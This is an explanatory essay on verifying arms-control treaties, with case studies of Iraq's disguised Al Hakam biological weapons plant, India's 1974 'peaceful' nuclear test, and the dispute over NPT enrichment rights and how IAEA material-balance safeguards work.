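A new working group is discussing seven subjects, one of which is compliance and verification, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. By September 2026 it had five days of negotiations left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but were still deeply divided over trade. Some members wanted easier access to biological materials for peaceful purposes, while others insisted on their right to refuse exports that might help someone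 build a weapon.

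## Iraq's biological weapons plant built as an animal-feed factory

UN inspectors in Iraq could enter sites without notice and demand records, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. Even so, Iraq did not admit that Al Hakam was a biological weapons plant until almost four years after the inspectors first visited it. Iraq had told them that the plant was for making animal feed. The inspectors' best evidence against this claim was import figures for a common hospital supply.

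### Iraq's legal position

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, according to the *Compendium*, a history of the programme by UNMOVIC, the second of two UN inspection bodies. Article I therefore did not yet bind Iraq when it built Al Hakam in 1988. As a signatory, it had a weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which is hard to reconcile with producing anthrax for bombs. Iraq had also ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

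After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991, which required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and all related research, development and manufacturing facilities. These obligations were much stricter than the convention's, which does not mention research. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the first inspection body, supervised the disarmament.

Civilian biology remained legal in Iraq, which still needed vaccines, hospital laboratories and breweries. By late 1995 inspectors were monitoring 79 sites that had equipment or expertise useful for making weapons. A weapons plant could escape destruction if Iraq persuaded the inspectors that it was a civilian site.

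Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons. That August it acknowledged a military research programme, which it later said had employed ten people and produced ten papers. It described this work as defensive, much as Moscow had described its own. After 1995 it said instead that it had sought the weapons because it feared its enemies in the region had them or were developing them. That may have been its real motive, but it does not excuse hiding the programme from inspectors after Resolution 687.

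### A secret site and some borrowed equipment

Iraq built Al Hakam in the desert about 60 kilometres from Baghdad between March and December 1988. No foreign contractor worked there, and other Iraqi organisations placed the plant's orders. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* attributes this secrecy to an earlier mistake. Iraq had let foreign companies largely design and build its main chemical weapons complex, and their presence had exposed its purpose.

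Secrecy protected Al Hakam during the 1991 war. The coalition bombed a baby milk factory and a veterinary company that it suspected of weapons work, but it left Al Hakam alone because nobody had identified it. Governments later gave the UN inspectors lists of suspected sites, but Al Hakam was not on them, and none of the listed sites that the inspectors visited turned out to have been part of the programme.

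Iraq hardly needed a civilian cover story for Al Hakam before the war. It gave the UN one in May 1991, when it declared the site as a plant for future production of vaccines or products such as single-cell protein, a feed made from yeast or other microbes. By 1995 Iraq was claiming that the plant had only ever been meant for feed.

Some of Al Hakam's equipment had come from civilian work. Iraq had tried to buy large fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow, but the foreign suppliers could not get export licences, so it moved fermenters there from a veterinary laboratory and a small feed plant. The export controls probably slowed the programme, but they could not stop Iraq from using equipment it had already bought for peaceful purposes.

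Iraq also took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Daura, on the edge of Baghdad. A foreign company had built it as a genuine vaccine plant, and the disease is endemic in Iraq. The plant could make 12 million doses a year but never made more than 900,000 after 1984. In late 1990 Iraq stopped vaccine production, put up brick walls inside the building and used it to make botulinum toxin for about two months. It then removed the walls and went back to making vaccine.

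Inspectors visited Al Daura from 1991. They saw that it could make biological agents, but concluded that it was legitimate because they found, correctly, that its original design had not changed. A few weeks of prohibited work in a real vaccine plant had left very little to see, and the inspectors took extensive samples only after Iraq's admission.

### What did not fit a feed plant

The inspectors who first visited Al Hakam in September 1991 were suspicious. Air-defence units surrounded the site, some of its buildings resembled bunkers, and Iraq had built it hurriedly. Producing feed there also seemed to make little economic sense. But a laboratory found no biological agents in their samples, and inspectors visited only once in each of the next two years.

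The inspectors also wrongly assumed that Al Hakam could not have handled dangerous microbes, because it had few of the safety barriers they expected in a plant that did. According to UNMOVIC, they were applying the standards of the laboratories and factories they knew. Iraq later explained that it had accepted some risk of contamination.

By April 1995 the inspectors were also making the opposite argument, that the design included costly safety features a feed plant would not need, such as an elaborate air-filtration system for the animal house (UNSCOM 1995). Iraq said the system was meant to stop animal diseases from spreading. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another building, Iraq said that page of the plans had been lost. The site had more protection than a feed plant needed but less than the inspectors expected of a weapons plant, and either observation alone could have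 misled them.

The paperwork was stronger evidence against Iraq's account of the plant. Iraq claimed to have planned one of the world's largest single-cell protein plants, but could not produce a public announcement of the project or any document from the construction period that described it as purely civilian. It had also falsified a certificate for one fermenter to say that the machine would go to a different site under a different organisation. A government might have reasons to hide a civilian plant in wartime, but it is hard to think of a good reason to hide a feed plant from the company supplying its fermenter.

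Al Hakam's equipment was also too small for the commercial feed plant Iraq claimed it was. When Iraq began to plan commercial feed production there in 1992, it called for a 50,000-litre fermenter to make about 500 tonnes a year. The largest fermenters it had installed before the war held less than 2,000 litres. In 1994 the plant made 6.5 tonnes of protein from brewery waste, little more than 1 per cent of the planned annual output. At the end of 1995 the building for the large fermenter still had no doors, windows, electricity or water.

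The plant also made about 50 tonnes a year of a powder containing bacteria that kill crop pests. Farmers disliked it because they had to apply it by hand, one plant at a time. When an Iraqi research centre tested samples in July 1995, the powder killed fewer than a quarter of the larvae. A scientist in the weapons programme later called it "not a profitable endeavour".

Poor output is weak evidence by itself. Many state factories lose money, pilot plants are supposed to be small, and Iraq blamed UN sanctions for its shortage of parts. UNMOVIC suspected that the expansion was part of a plan to preserve the site's capabilities, but it also thought Iraq may have meant the factory to make civilian goods whenever it did not need weapons. If so, the feed business was real, but the same staff and equipment could have returned to weapons work.

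### Counting the growth medium

Microbes grow in a nutrient called a growth medium. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections, but producing bacteria in bulk takes a great deal. The inspectors therefore compared the growth medium Iraq had acquired with what it had used, destroyed or still held, a method called a material balance. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, the inspectors did this in an autumn 1994 review that strengthened their suspicions about Al Hakam.

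In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing office imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, supposedly for the health ministry. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted almost 200 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

The inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. The last two rows of the table allow generously for hospital use, on the assumption that every Iraqi hospital drew only on this shipment for seven years.

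| Growth medium imported in 1988 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported | Nearly 39 |
| Found in storage | About 22 |
| Missing | About 17 |
| Maximum hospital use, 1988 to 1994, at Iraq's stated rate | 1.4 |
| Missing after that allowance | About 15.6 |

Iraq said that the size of the order was a one-off mistake. It claimed that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of medium to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. Riots did break out in much of the country in 1991, so the story could have been true. But it could not be checked, because the hospitals that had supposedly received the medium were all in areas where there had been riots, and none were in Baghdad.

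UNSCOM tested the explanation against other facts:

- The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less, because medium spoils soon after someone opens it.
- The shipment consisted of only a few types, and left out those that hospitals use most.
- Iraq did not send the hospitals any replacement, though it had tonnes of the same medium in good condition.
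- The health ministry had its own import office, which went on buying normal small quantities. Within months of one bulk purchase it ordered a few kilograms of the same products.
- More large packages arrived in 1989 and 1990, which would have made it a repeated mistake.

Iraq offered documents showing deliveries to a health ministry warehouse, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

The inspectors' case was strong because a single innocent mistake, such as a hospital manager ordering too much or the wrong package, could not explain all of the quantity, the drums, the choice of products and the later purchases. The case also needed only a rough estimate of hospital use. If Iraq had understated its hospitals' needs by a factor of five, they would still have used only 7 tonnes in seven years, well short of the missing 17 tonnes.

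The balance did not prove that Iraq had made weapons, because it did not show where the medium had gone or which microbes had grown in it. The inspectors concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the medium to produce agents for weapons. That caution was justified, but by then Iraq had to supply a better explanation, since nobody disputed the import and the first explanation had been discredited.

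### The admission of July 1995

By mid-1995 Iraq badly wanted the Security Council to lift its sanctions, and the inspectors had resolved most of their questions about missiles and chemical weapons. According to UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, offered to settle the biological question in late June if the inspectors first declared the other subjects closed.

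On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from the inspectors, including their work on the growth medium. Iraq said the June report had encouraged it enough to make the admission. Both probably contributed, because the missing medium was keeping sanctions in place. The Soviet Union had no comparable incentive to give up its story about contaminated meat.

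According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), the inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had tailored its new account of production to explain the missing growth medium. Publishing a material balance has this weakness in general, because the other side learns what total its next declaration has to reach.

General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted that month. It admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and to using Al Daura and an agricultural research centre. It blamed Kamel for hiding all this from the country's leaders, which is hard to believe because the armed forces had deployed the weapons. The inspectors also obtained a large store of documents.

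Iraq admitted the production at Al Hakam five weeks before Kamel defected, although people often credit him with exposing the programme. But the material balance had not revealed that Iraq had used Al Daura or filled bombs and warheads, and more accounting probably would not have either.

### Demolition, with three exceptions

At the end of 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq to stop all activity at the sites that had contributed most to the programme. Its team returned in May and June 1996 to supervise the demolition of Al Hakam with explosives. Equipment from Al Daura and another site was taken there to be destroyed, according to *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, the Federation of American Scientists' collection of UN findings. Iraq also had to destroy the growth medium it had bought for the programme.

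By then Al Hakam had been making feed and pesticide for several years, and UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had resumed biological weapons work after 1991. Resolution 687 still justified demolishing the plant, because it covered facilities that had made weapons, whatever they made later. There was also some reason to worry about the future. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, thought Iraq meant to restart the programme one day. It based this partly on Iraq's research into making its own growth medium, though it had no direct evidence that anyone had used that medium to produce anthrax.

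UNSCOM made one small exemption at Iraq's request, letting it keep three industrial chillers from Al Hakam for use in hospitals. Iraq then moved one without the required notice, saying it was for a production line at an industrial plant. Nobody has suggested that the chiller was for weapons, but Iraq had obtained it for a stated humanitarian purpose and used it for something else within months. The inspectors noticed because they had tagged the chiller, and they put a camera beside it. In September 1996 Iraq asked for permission to move all three chillers to hospitals.

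### The trailers of 2003

In April and May 2003, soon after the invasion, Kurdish and American forces found two trailers in northern Iraq carrying a large metal vessel and equipment for handling gas. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, had described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. US Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented Curveball's claims to the Security Council that February. On 28 May the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that the trailers were mobile plants for biological agents.

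Iraqi officials said that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, which artillery units use to measure the wind, but the two agencies considered this a cover story. In its 2004 report, the survey group concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers only to generate hydrogen, and that making biological agents in them would have been impractical. Curveball later admitted that he had invented his account.

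Al Hakam makes the agencies' mistake easier to understand. Iraq had falsely claimed an innocent purpose for a plant full of tanks and pipes. Early tests on the trailers found no biological agents, but the 1991 samples from Al Hakam had also been negative. An analyst who remembered that case had a reason to discount both the denial and the tests. But an analyst who reasons this way could never be convinced by an honest explanation.

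The analysts had no evidence about the trailers comparable to the growth medium, such as bulk supplies traced to them or forged delivery papers. They relied on the trailers' resemblance to what an informant had described, and the informant's story had led them to look for such a machine.

### Equipment, quantities and people

Inspectors can seldom tell what a site is for from its biological equipment. UNMOVIC observes that all such equipment is dual-use and that none has features that clearly mark it as intended for weapons, whereas some missile parts and chemicals have no other use. Inspectors could misidentify even the weapons themselves. In October 1991 UN inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs made for biological agents, believing Iraq's claim that they were chemical munitions, although the bombs had unexplained black stripes and an unusual internal coating.

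UNMOVIC advised bringing in people who know the civilian industry. A specialist in feed production could have judged whether Al Hakam's design, staffing and budget suited a feed plant, but the early inspectors were mostly weapons experts. The same advice applies to the trailers, since an engineer who makes hydrogen would have been better placed to recognise a hydrogen generator.

Inspectors who track quantities can detect a discrepancy without knowing where the prohibited work took place, but they need to count the right thing. Nuclear inspectors can account for the uranium itself, but counting vials of bacteria would have been of little use because a single vial can produce any amount. Growth medium was a better choice because microbes consume it and Iraq bought it from foreign suppliers, who kept records. A country that made its own medium would have left fewer records to check.

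Material that inspectors cannot account for may also have been destroyed. Iraq said that it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, without witnesses and on an oral order whose date nobody could remember. In December 1995, UNSCOM (1995) still could not establish how much agent Iraq had made or destroyed. Before the invasion, Powell cited unaccounted-for anthrax as evidence of a continuing threat, but UNMOVIC later judged that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991. The unaccounted-for material was good evidence that Iraq had lied about the past but much weaker evidence that weapons remained, because a failure to keep records looked the same as an attempt to hide a stockpile.

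Inspectors can learn things from people that equipment and quantities don't show, including who gave the orders and why. UNMOVIC recommends conducting interviews, examining financial records and tracing who works for whom. At Al Hakam, the chain of command was more revealing than the isolated site, which a real feed company might have had good reasons to choose. The supposed feed plant belonged to a research centre that had started as a branch of the intelligence and security service, which would be unusual for a feed company.

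Informants' claims need the same checking as governments' claims. Inspectors could compare what Iraq disclosed after Kamel's departure with documents and the remains of the weapons. In 1996 they found anthrax spores at Al Hakam's dump sites, and by March 2003 they had accounted for 128 of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq by then said it had destroyed. American analysts had no direct access to the informant Curveball before the war, and UN inspectors in Iraq in the months before the invasion found no mobile laboratories.

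## Peaceful nuclear explosions and India's 1974 test

A nuclear explosive for digging a canal is very nearly a bomb, so inspectors could not tell the two apart by what a country had bought, as they eventually could with weapons plants and feed factories in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union still ran peaceful nuclear explosion programmes, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised other countries a share of the benefits. On 18 May 1974 India set off its first nuclear device and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes only.

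### Digging with nuclear explosives

A nuclear charge buried at a shallow depth blasts a crater, so a row of charges could in principle dig a canal. A deeper charge leaves a cavity and cracks the rock around it, which can free trapped gas or create storage space.

The United States announced its programme, Plowshare, in 1958. According to the Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the programme carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973, with 35 separate detonations. The department lists 15 of these tests as experiments to develop the devices themselves.

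The most ambitious plan was a new canal through Panama. *The Nuclear Testing Program* estimates that it would have required about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons, and people would have had to leave the area for the duration. The United States never dug it. Three experiments increased the flow of natural gas, but the gas contained radioactive tritium, and the Department of Energy estimates that 25 years of production would have recovered only 15 to 40 per cent of the $82 million invested. The programme ended in the mid-1970s.

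The Soviet programme was larger and more practical. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988. Geologists used 39 of them to map the structure of the earth's crust with shock waves. Another 25 made underground storage cavities for the gas industry, and five were meant to put out gas-well fires. Nordyke, who had worked at the American laboratory that ran Plowshare, says five applications reached industrial use.

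The United States and the Soviet Union each suspected the other of using peaceful explosions for weapons testing. In 1958 a Soviet delegate called Plowshare a "cover" for continued bomb tests. When the first Soviet peaceful explosion spread radioactivity as far as Japan in 1965, the United States took it for a weapons test that had leaked. The Soviet Union described three later explosions, in 1969 and 1970, as experiments in making reservoirs. Unconfirmed newspaper reports have since claimed that it was looking for a site to test megaton weapons, and Nordyke thinks the history of Soviet testing is consistent with that.

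### The promise in Article V

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives, even for peaceful purposes. Article I bans transfers of "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" (IAEA Bulletin, *Text of the NPT*, 1985), and Article II uses the same phrase in its ban on manufacture.

In return, Article V offers those states the potential benefits of peaceful explosions, without discrimination and under international observation. The price of the devices is to be as low as possible and to exclude research and development costs. A nuclear power would bring and fire the device, and the customer would receive only the result, such as a canal or gas. The customer would never possess the explosive, so nobody would have to judge whether its intentions were peaceful. The International Atomic Energy Agency drew up guidelines for observing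 such explosions, but no country ever received one under Article V.

India objected to depending on this service. According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, it regarded peaceful explosions as part of its right to all peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and dismissed the American offer to supply them commercially as "atomic apartheid". Canada tried to change Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's mind in April 1968 with a memorandum that cited the promised benefits. The State Department's *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968) reports that she replied that the treaty merely consolidated the position of the nuclear "haves and have nots", and that she saw no advantage in signing.

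India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its 1974 test could not have breached the treaty. The dispute is about whether the test broke promises India had made to its suppliers in the 1950s.

### What India promised its suppliers

Canada agreed to provide the research reactor, later called CIRUS, as aid. Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises the agreement as limiting the reactor's use to "peaceful purposes only". The Carnegie Endowment (2006) describes the promise as also covering the related nuclear material.

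The United States sold India heavy water, which the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test, records that India agreed to use the heavy water in connection with "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". As these documents report them, neither promise mentioned explosions. Both countries made their deals with India before Plowshare existed.

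The arrangements for checking these promises were weak. In February 1960 Canada proposed terms for the fuel in a confidential letter to Prime Minister Nehru. India would use any plutonium from Canadian fuel only for peaceful purposes, but it would keep the records and carry out the inspections itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, with a jointly written report. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although the reactor would also burn Indian fuel. Canada conceded in the letter that nobody could tell which plutonium came from which fuel.

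A Canadian diplomat showed the letter to an American official, who replied that the Canadians had "no safeguards". According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), the diplomat privately agreed that the terms were bad. He said that the original agreement had contained no inspections, and that Canada had feared India would otherwise finish the reactor alone and that Canada's reputation would suffer if the reactor then failed.

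India later extracted plutonium for the test from CIRUS's spent fuel, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents.

### Was a peaceful explosion a peaceful use?

India argued that it could use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. After the test, its government said it was studying uses in mining and earth-moving and had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

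The United States had rejected this reading four years earlier. In a 1970 note to India, it said it would not consider any use of CIRUS plutonium in an explosive to be peaceful, whatever the intended purpose. India disagreed. In 1971, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to Gandhi warning that an explosive made with Canadian help would force Canada to reconsider its nuclear cooperation. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements around a hypothetical event.

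India had a respectable argument based on the wording of its 1956 agreement with the United States. "Peaceful purposes" does not obviously exclude using a nuclear explosive to dig a canal, and the United States was calling its own nuclear explosions peaceful. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind India, but it showed that many governments accepted the category. The American note gave one party's interpretation, which could not by itself change the agreement.

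The suppliers had the stronger argument about the purpose of their assistance. They had offered nuclear help on the understanding that it would not lead to weapons, and a working explosive device has most of what a weapon needs. After 1970 India also knew exactly what the United States objected to. But neither supplier had persuaded India to accept its reading in writing, so the disagreement was unresolved when India tested.

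India had not concealed its legal position. Schneider reviewed its earlier statements, including Gandhi's remark in 1973 that India was studying the geological aspects of nuclear explosives, and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here." India kept its preparations for the test secret, however. In 1972 Canadian officials had thought it "impossible" for India to move towards a test without giving some sign, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

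Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days of the test, saying it saw no difference between developing explosives for peaceful and for military use. It ended nuclear cooperation in 1976. The Carnegie Endowment later wrote that India "cheated on its commitments". The American reaction was milder. In June 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1974).

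The strongest evidence against India's description of the test as peaceful came from Raja Ramanna, the Indian scientist who had led the work on the device. In 1997 Ramanna, who by then no longer spoke for the government, told an Indian news agency that the device had been a bomb and that the test had not been all that peaceful. The motives had been mixed from the beginning. India authorised theoretical work on peaceful underground explosions in November 1964, and NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* describes scientists who wanted to prove they could explode a device and security officials who wanted a deterrent against China.

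India's later conduct does not settle the question either. It waited 24 years before testing again, which suggests it was not in a hurry to arm, but it never used a nuclear explosive for mining or earthmoving.

### One device for both purposes

India would have gained almost the same military knowledge even if its leaders had sincerely wanted only peaceful explosions. American officials called India's plans "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability, according to the National Security Archive. A state that can build a nuclear charge to dig a canal has solved the hardest part of building a bomb, though it still has to make the charge small and robust enough to deliver.

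The United States had recognised this problem in its own programme. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission noted that the designs for peaceful and military devices were very similar, and it classified the whole Plowshare project as secret. Its scientists later designed special explosives that released less radioactivity, so a device's design could give some indication of its intended use. But those designs came from an experienced weapons laboratory and took many tests to develop, so a country making its first device could hardly have started with them.

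Limiting the number of explosions would not have helped much. Killing one more whale than research requires does little harm to the whaling moratorium, but a single successful nuclear explosion can prove a design. The only useful limit for states without nuclear weapons is therefore zero, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes on those that join.

### The attempted repair of 1976

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Either could have evaded the limit by describing a larger test as a construction project, so they closed this loophole with the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed in May 1976.

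Under the treaty, any explosion at a weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere had to meet the rules for peaceful ones. The negotiators looked for a way to allow individual peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons without giving the military any benefit, but found none, according to the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*. The 150-kiloton limit therefore applied to both weapons tests and individual peaceful explosions, but several charges fired close together could total up to 1,500 kilotons if none exceeded 150.

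Each side had to notify the other of every explosion's purpose, place, date, planned yield, depth and geology, and report the results afterwards. The checks increased with the planned total yield:

| Planned total yield | Checks, in addition to the exchange of data |
|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | Remote monitoring only, with no observers |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Observers, if both sides agreed they were needed |
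| 150 to 500 kilotons (groups only) | Observers with a right to measure each explosion on site |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons (groups only) | The same, plus a local network of seismometers to detect undeclared explosions |

The State Department called the observers a "singular breakthrough" because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its territory. These measures could show that an explosion was within the limit and that the site matched the declared project, but not what the weapons designers had learned from the explosion.

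The treaty dealt with that problem in an agreed statement, which defined "peaceful application" to exclude developing or testing an explosive. More than half of Plowshare's tests would not have qualified under that definition, although the United States had carried out its device-development tests at its weapons test site, where the new rules would have treated them as weapons tests anyway.

The limits made the exemption easier to verify but less useful, because they excluded the projects that had made peaceful explosions attractive. The charges in the Panama plan would have averaged 480 kilotons, more than three times the new maximum. Soviet engineers had proposed firing up to 20 charges at once for a canal between the Pechora and Kama rivers, with a total yield of up to 3,000 kilotons, twice the limit for a group.

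The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after both programmes had ended. Its yield limit also did not address the Indian case. The limit could restrict what the superpowers gained from another explosion because they already had nuclear weapons, but a country without them would get most of the benefit from even a small explosion.

### Suppliers rewrite their contracts

Nuclear exporters responded to India's test by removing the ambiguity from their agreements. In December 1974 Canada began requiring its customers to make a binding promise not to use Canadian material or equipment for any nuclear explosive device, even one they called peaceful. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under guidelines published in 1978, they agreed to ask every customer for a formal assurance ruling out uses that would result in any nuclear explosive device.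 A US law passed that year made a similar guarantee a condition of new American agreements.

Under the new wording, an accuser would have to show only that someone had used the supplied material in an explosive, not what the customer had intended. That still requires tracing the material, so the new wording works best alongside inspections and records of the material.

Because of its test, India lost much of the foreign technical help on which its civil nuclear programme had depended, according to the National Security Archive. Pakistan had an active weapons programme by the mid-1970s. The test was probably one cause among several, since Pakistan had other reasons to want a bomb, including its defeat by India in 1971.

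The suppliers' group lifted most of its restrictions on India in 2008, even though India still had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and NTI records a new civil nuclear agreement with Canada in June 2010. But the suppliers did not return to the old wording. The 2007 agreement between India and the United States bars India from using supplied items for any nuclear explosive device or for research on one.

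### The test ban closes the exemption

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion", with no exception for peaceful ones. China had wanted to keep the option of peaceful explosions and gave way late in the negotiations. In return, a review conference may consider allowing them, but this would require consensus and a treaty amendment that rules out military benefits, so any single member can block it. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in light of the test ban, which leaves little of the article's original promise.

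The test ban has still not entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, the United States has signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still bars its non-nuclear members from having nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, but that ban has never applied to India. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear devices since 1996, and none claimed the explosions were for peaceful purposes.

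## Civil nuclear rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members from owning nuclear explosives, but it lets them make the uranium and plutonium used in them. Inspectors are supposed to confirm that the material stays in civil use. North Korea took the plutonium for its first bomb from a reactor it had described as civil. Iran denies ever wanting a bomb, but by June 2025 it held enough highly enriched uranium for about ten if enriched a little further. More than 20 other members have run nuclear power stations, many for decades, without building a weapon.

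### How Articles II, III and IV fit together

Article I bars the nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone else. Under Article II, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those members to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article IV provides that nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II. In 1995 the members agreed that use of the right must also conform with Article III, so a state that evades inspection has a weaker claim to it.

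*A Broken Bargain*, a paper by the British research group BASIC, describes a bargain in the treaty that ties the right to civil nuclear technology to safeguards and to the nuclear powers' duty to pursue disarmament. States without nuclear weapons often complain that they have kept their part and the nuclear powers have not.

Article II bans the manufacture of nuclear weapons but not the ability to manufacture them, and the treaty does not define "manufacture". In July 1968 William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, told the Senate that his government would count building a prototype as manufacture, along with making parts that had no use except in a nuclear explosive. It would not count enriching uranium or stockpiling nuclear material for a peaceful programme, provided that the state accepted safeguards.

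The standard safeguards agreement also lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine, since propulsion is a military use but not an explosive one. The state must first agree on arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks on such arrangements.

### The dispute over enrichment and reprocessing

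Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors depend on. Enrichment raises that share, usually to 3 to 5 per cent for a power station and to about 90 per cent for a weapon. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or in a bomb. A country can run nuclear power stations without either technology by buying its fuel abroad.

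Iran argues that Article IV covers enrichment. In a statement of its priorities, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) wrote that the treaty "reaffirms" the right, which implies that states had it before 1968. The words "research, production and use" are broad, and the article excludes no particular technology. Foster's testimony and later practice both support this reading. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, and Japan has also reprocessed spent fuel. At the 2010 review conference, the members agreed to respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle.

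American officials have taken a narrower view. In 2013 Wendy Sherman, then the chief American negotiator with Iran, told senators that Article IV does not mention a right to enrich. Some American specialists argue that Article IV protects only activities that inspectors can effectively safeguard, and that an enrichment plant fails this condition because its owner could switch to making weapons material faster than anyone could respond. Others concede that states in good standing may enrich but argue that a state loses the right, at least temporarily, when it breaks its safeguards agreement.

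Article IV preserves states' existing freedom to enrich uranium but does not grant a right to do so. This freedom exists because, under general international law, states may do what no rule forbids, so other rules can restrict it. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and in 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Suppliers may also refuse to sell the technology, although Article IV commits treaty parties to the "fullest possible" exchange of equipment for peaceful use.

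The argument that inspectors cannot safeguard enrichment is a good reason to negotiate a limit on it, but the argument is hard to find in the treaty. If Article IV already excluded enrichment, Germany and Japan would also be in breach, and no government claims that they are.

### Counting material to test a purpose

Inspectors cannot observe what a government intends to do with its uranium. They can check whether the uranium is where the government said it would be. Each state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and the agency compares the declarations with its own measurements. For each part of a plant it calculates a material balance:

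missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), 8 kg of plutonium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Critics have argued for decades that these figures are too high, because experienced designers need less.

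It also sets a detection time based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

Reactor fuel is comparatively easy to check because it comes in solid assemblies, which inspectors can count and seal. Large plants that handle powders, liquids or gases are harder because every measurement has an error. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 10 kg. One per cent is the agency's reference value for such plants. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want a 95 per cent chance of catching a real loss, the loss has to be at least 3.3 times the standard error, which is 33 kg, or more than four significant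 quantities. Cameras, seals and more frequent balances make a loss easier to detect, but in a large plant inspectors cannot prove from the accounts alone that nobody has taken enough for a bomb.

The biological convention has no comparable quantity test with a fixed unit, but this test measures only whether material has left civil use. A state can accumulate a hundred significant quantities and still pass, as long as all the material is there when inspectors come.

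### Changes after Iraq's hidden programme

Before 1991 inspectors mostly checked the material that states had declared. Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. In 1990 Iraq also planned to take highly enriched fuel from its safeguarded research reactors between two inspections. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War, when it had the same exceptional powers that helped expose Iraq's biological weapons.

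The agency's governing board then reaffirmed that inspectors could demand a special inspection of undeclared sites, and it began to use satellite images and intelligence from member states. Inspectors also started taking dust samples, in which a laboratory can find traces of unreported work.

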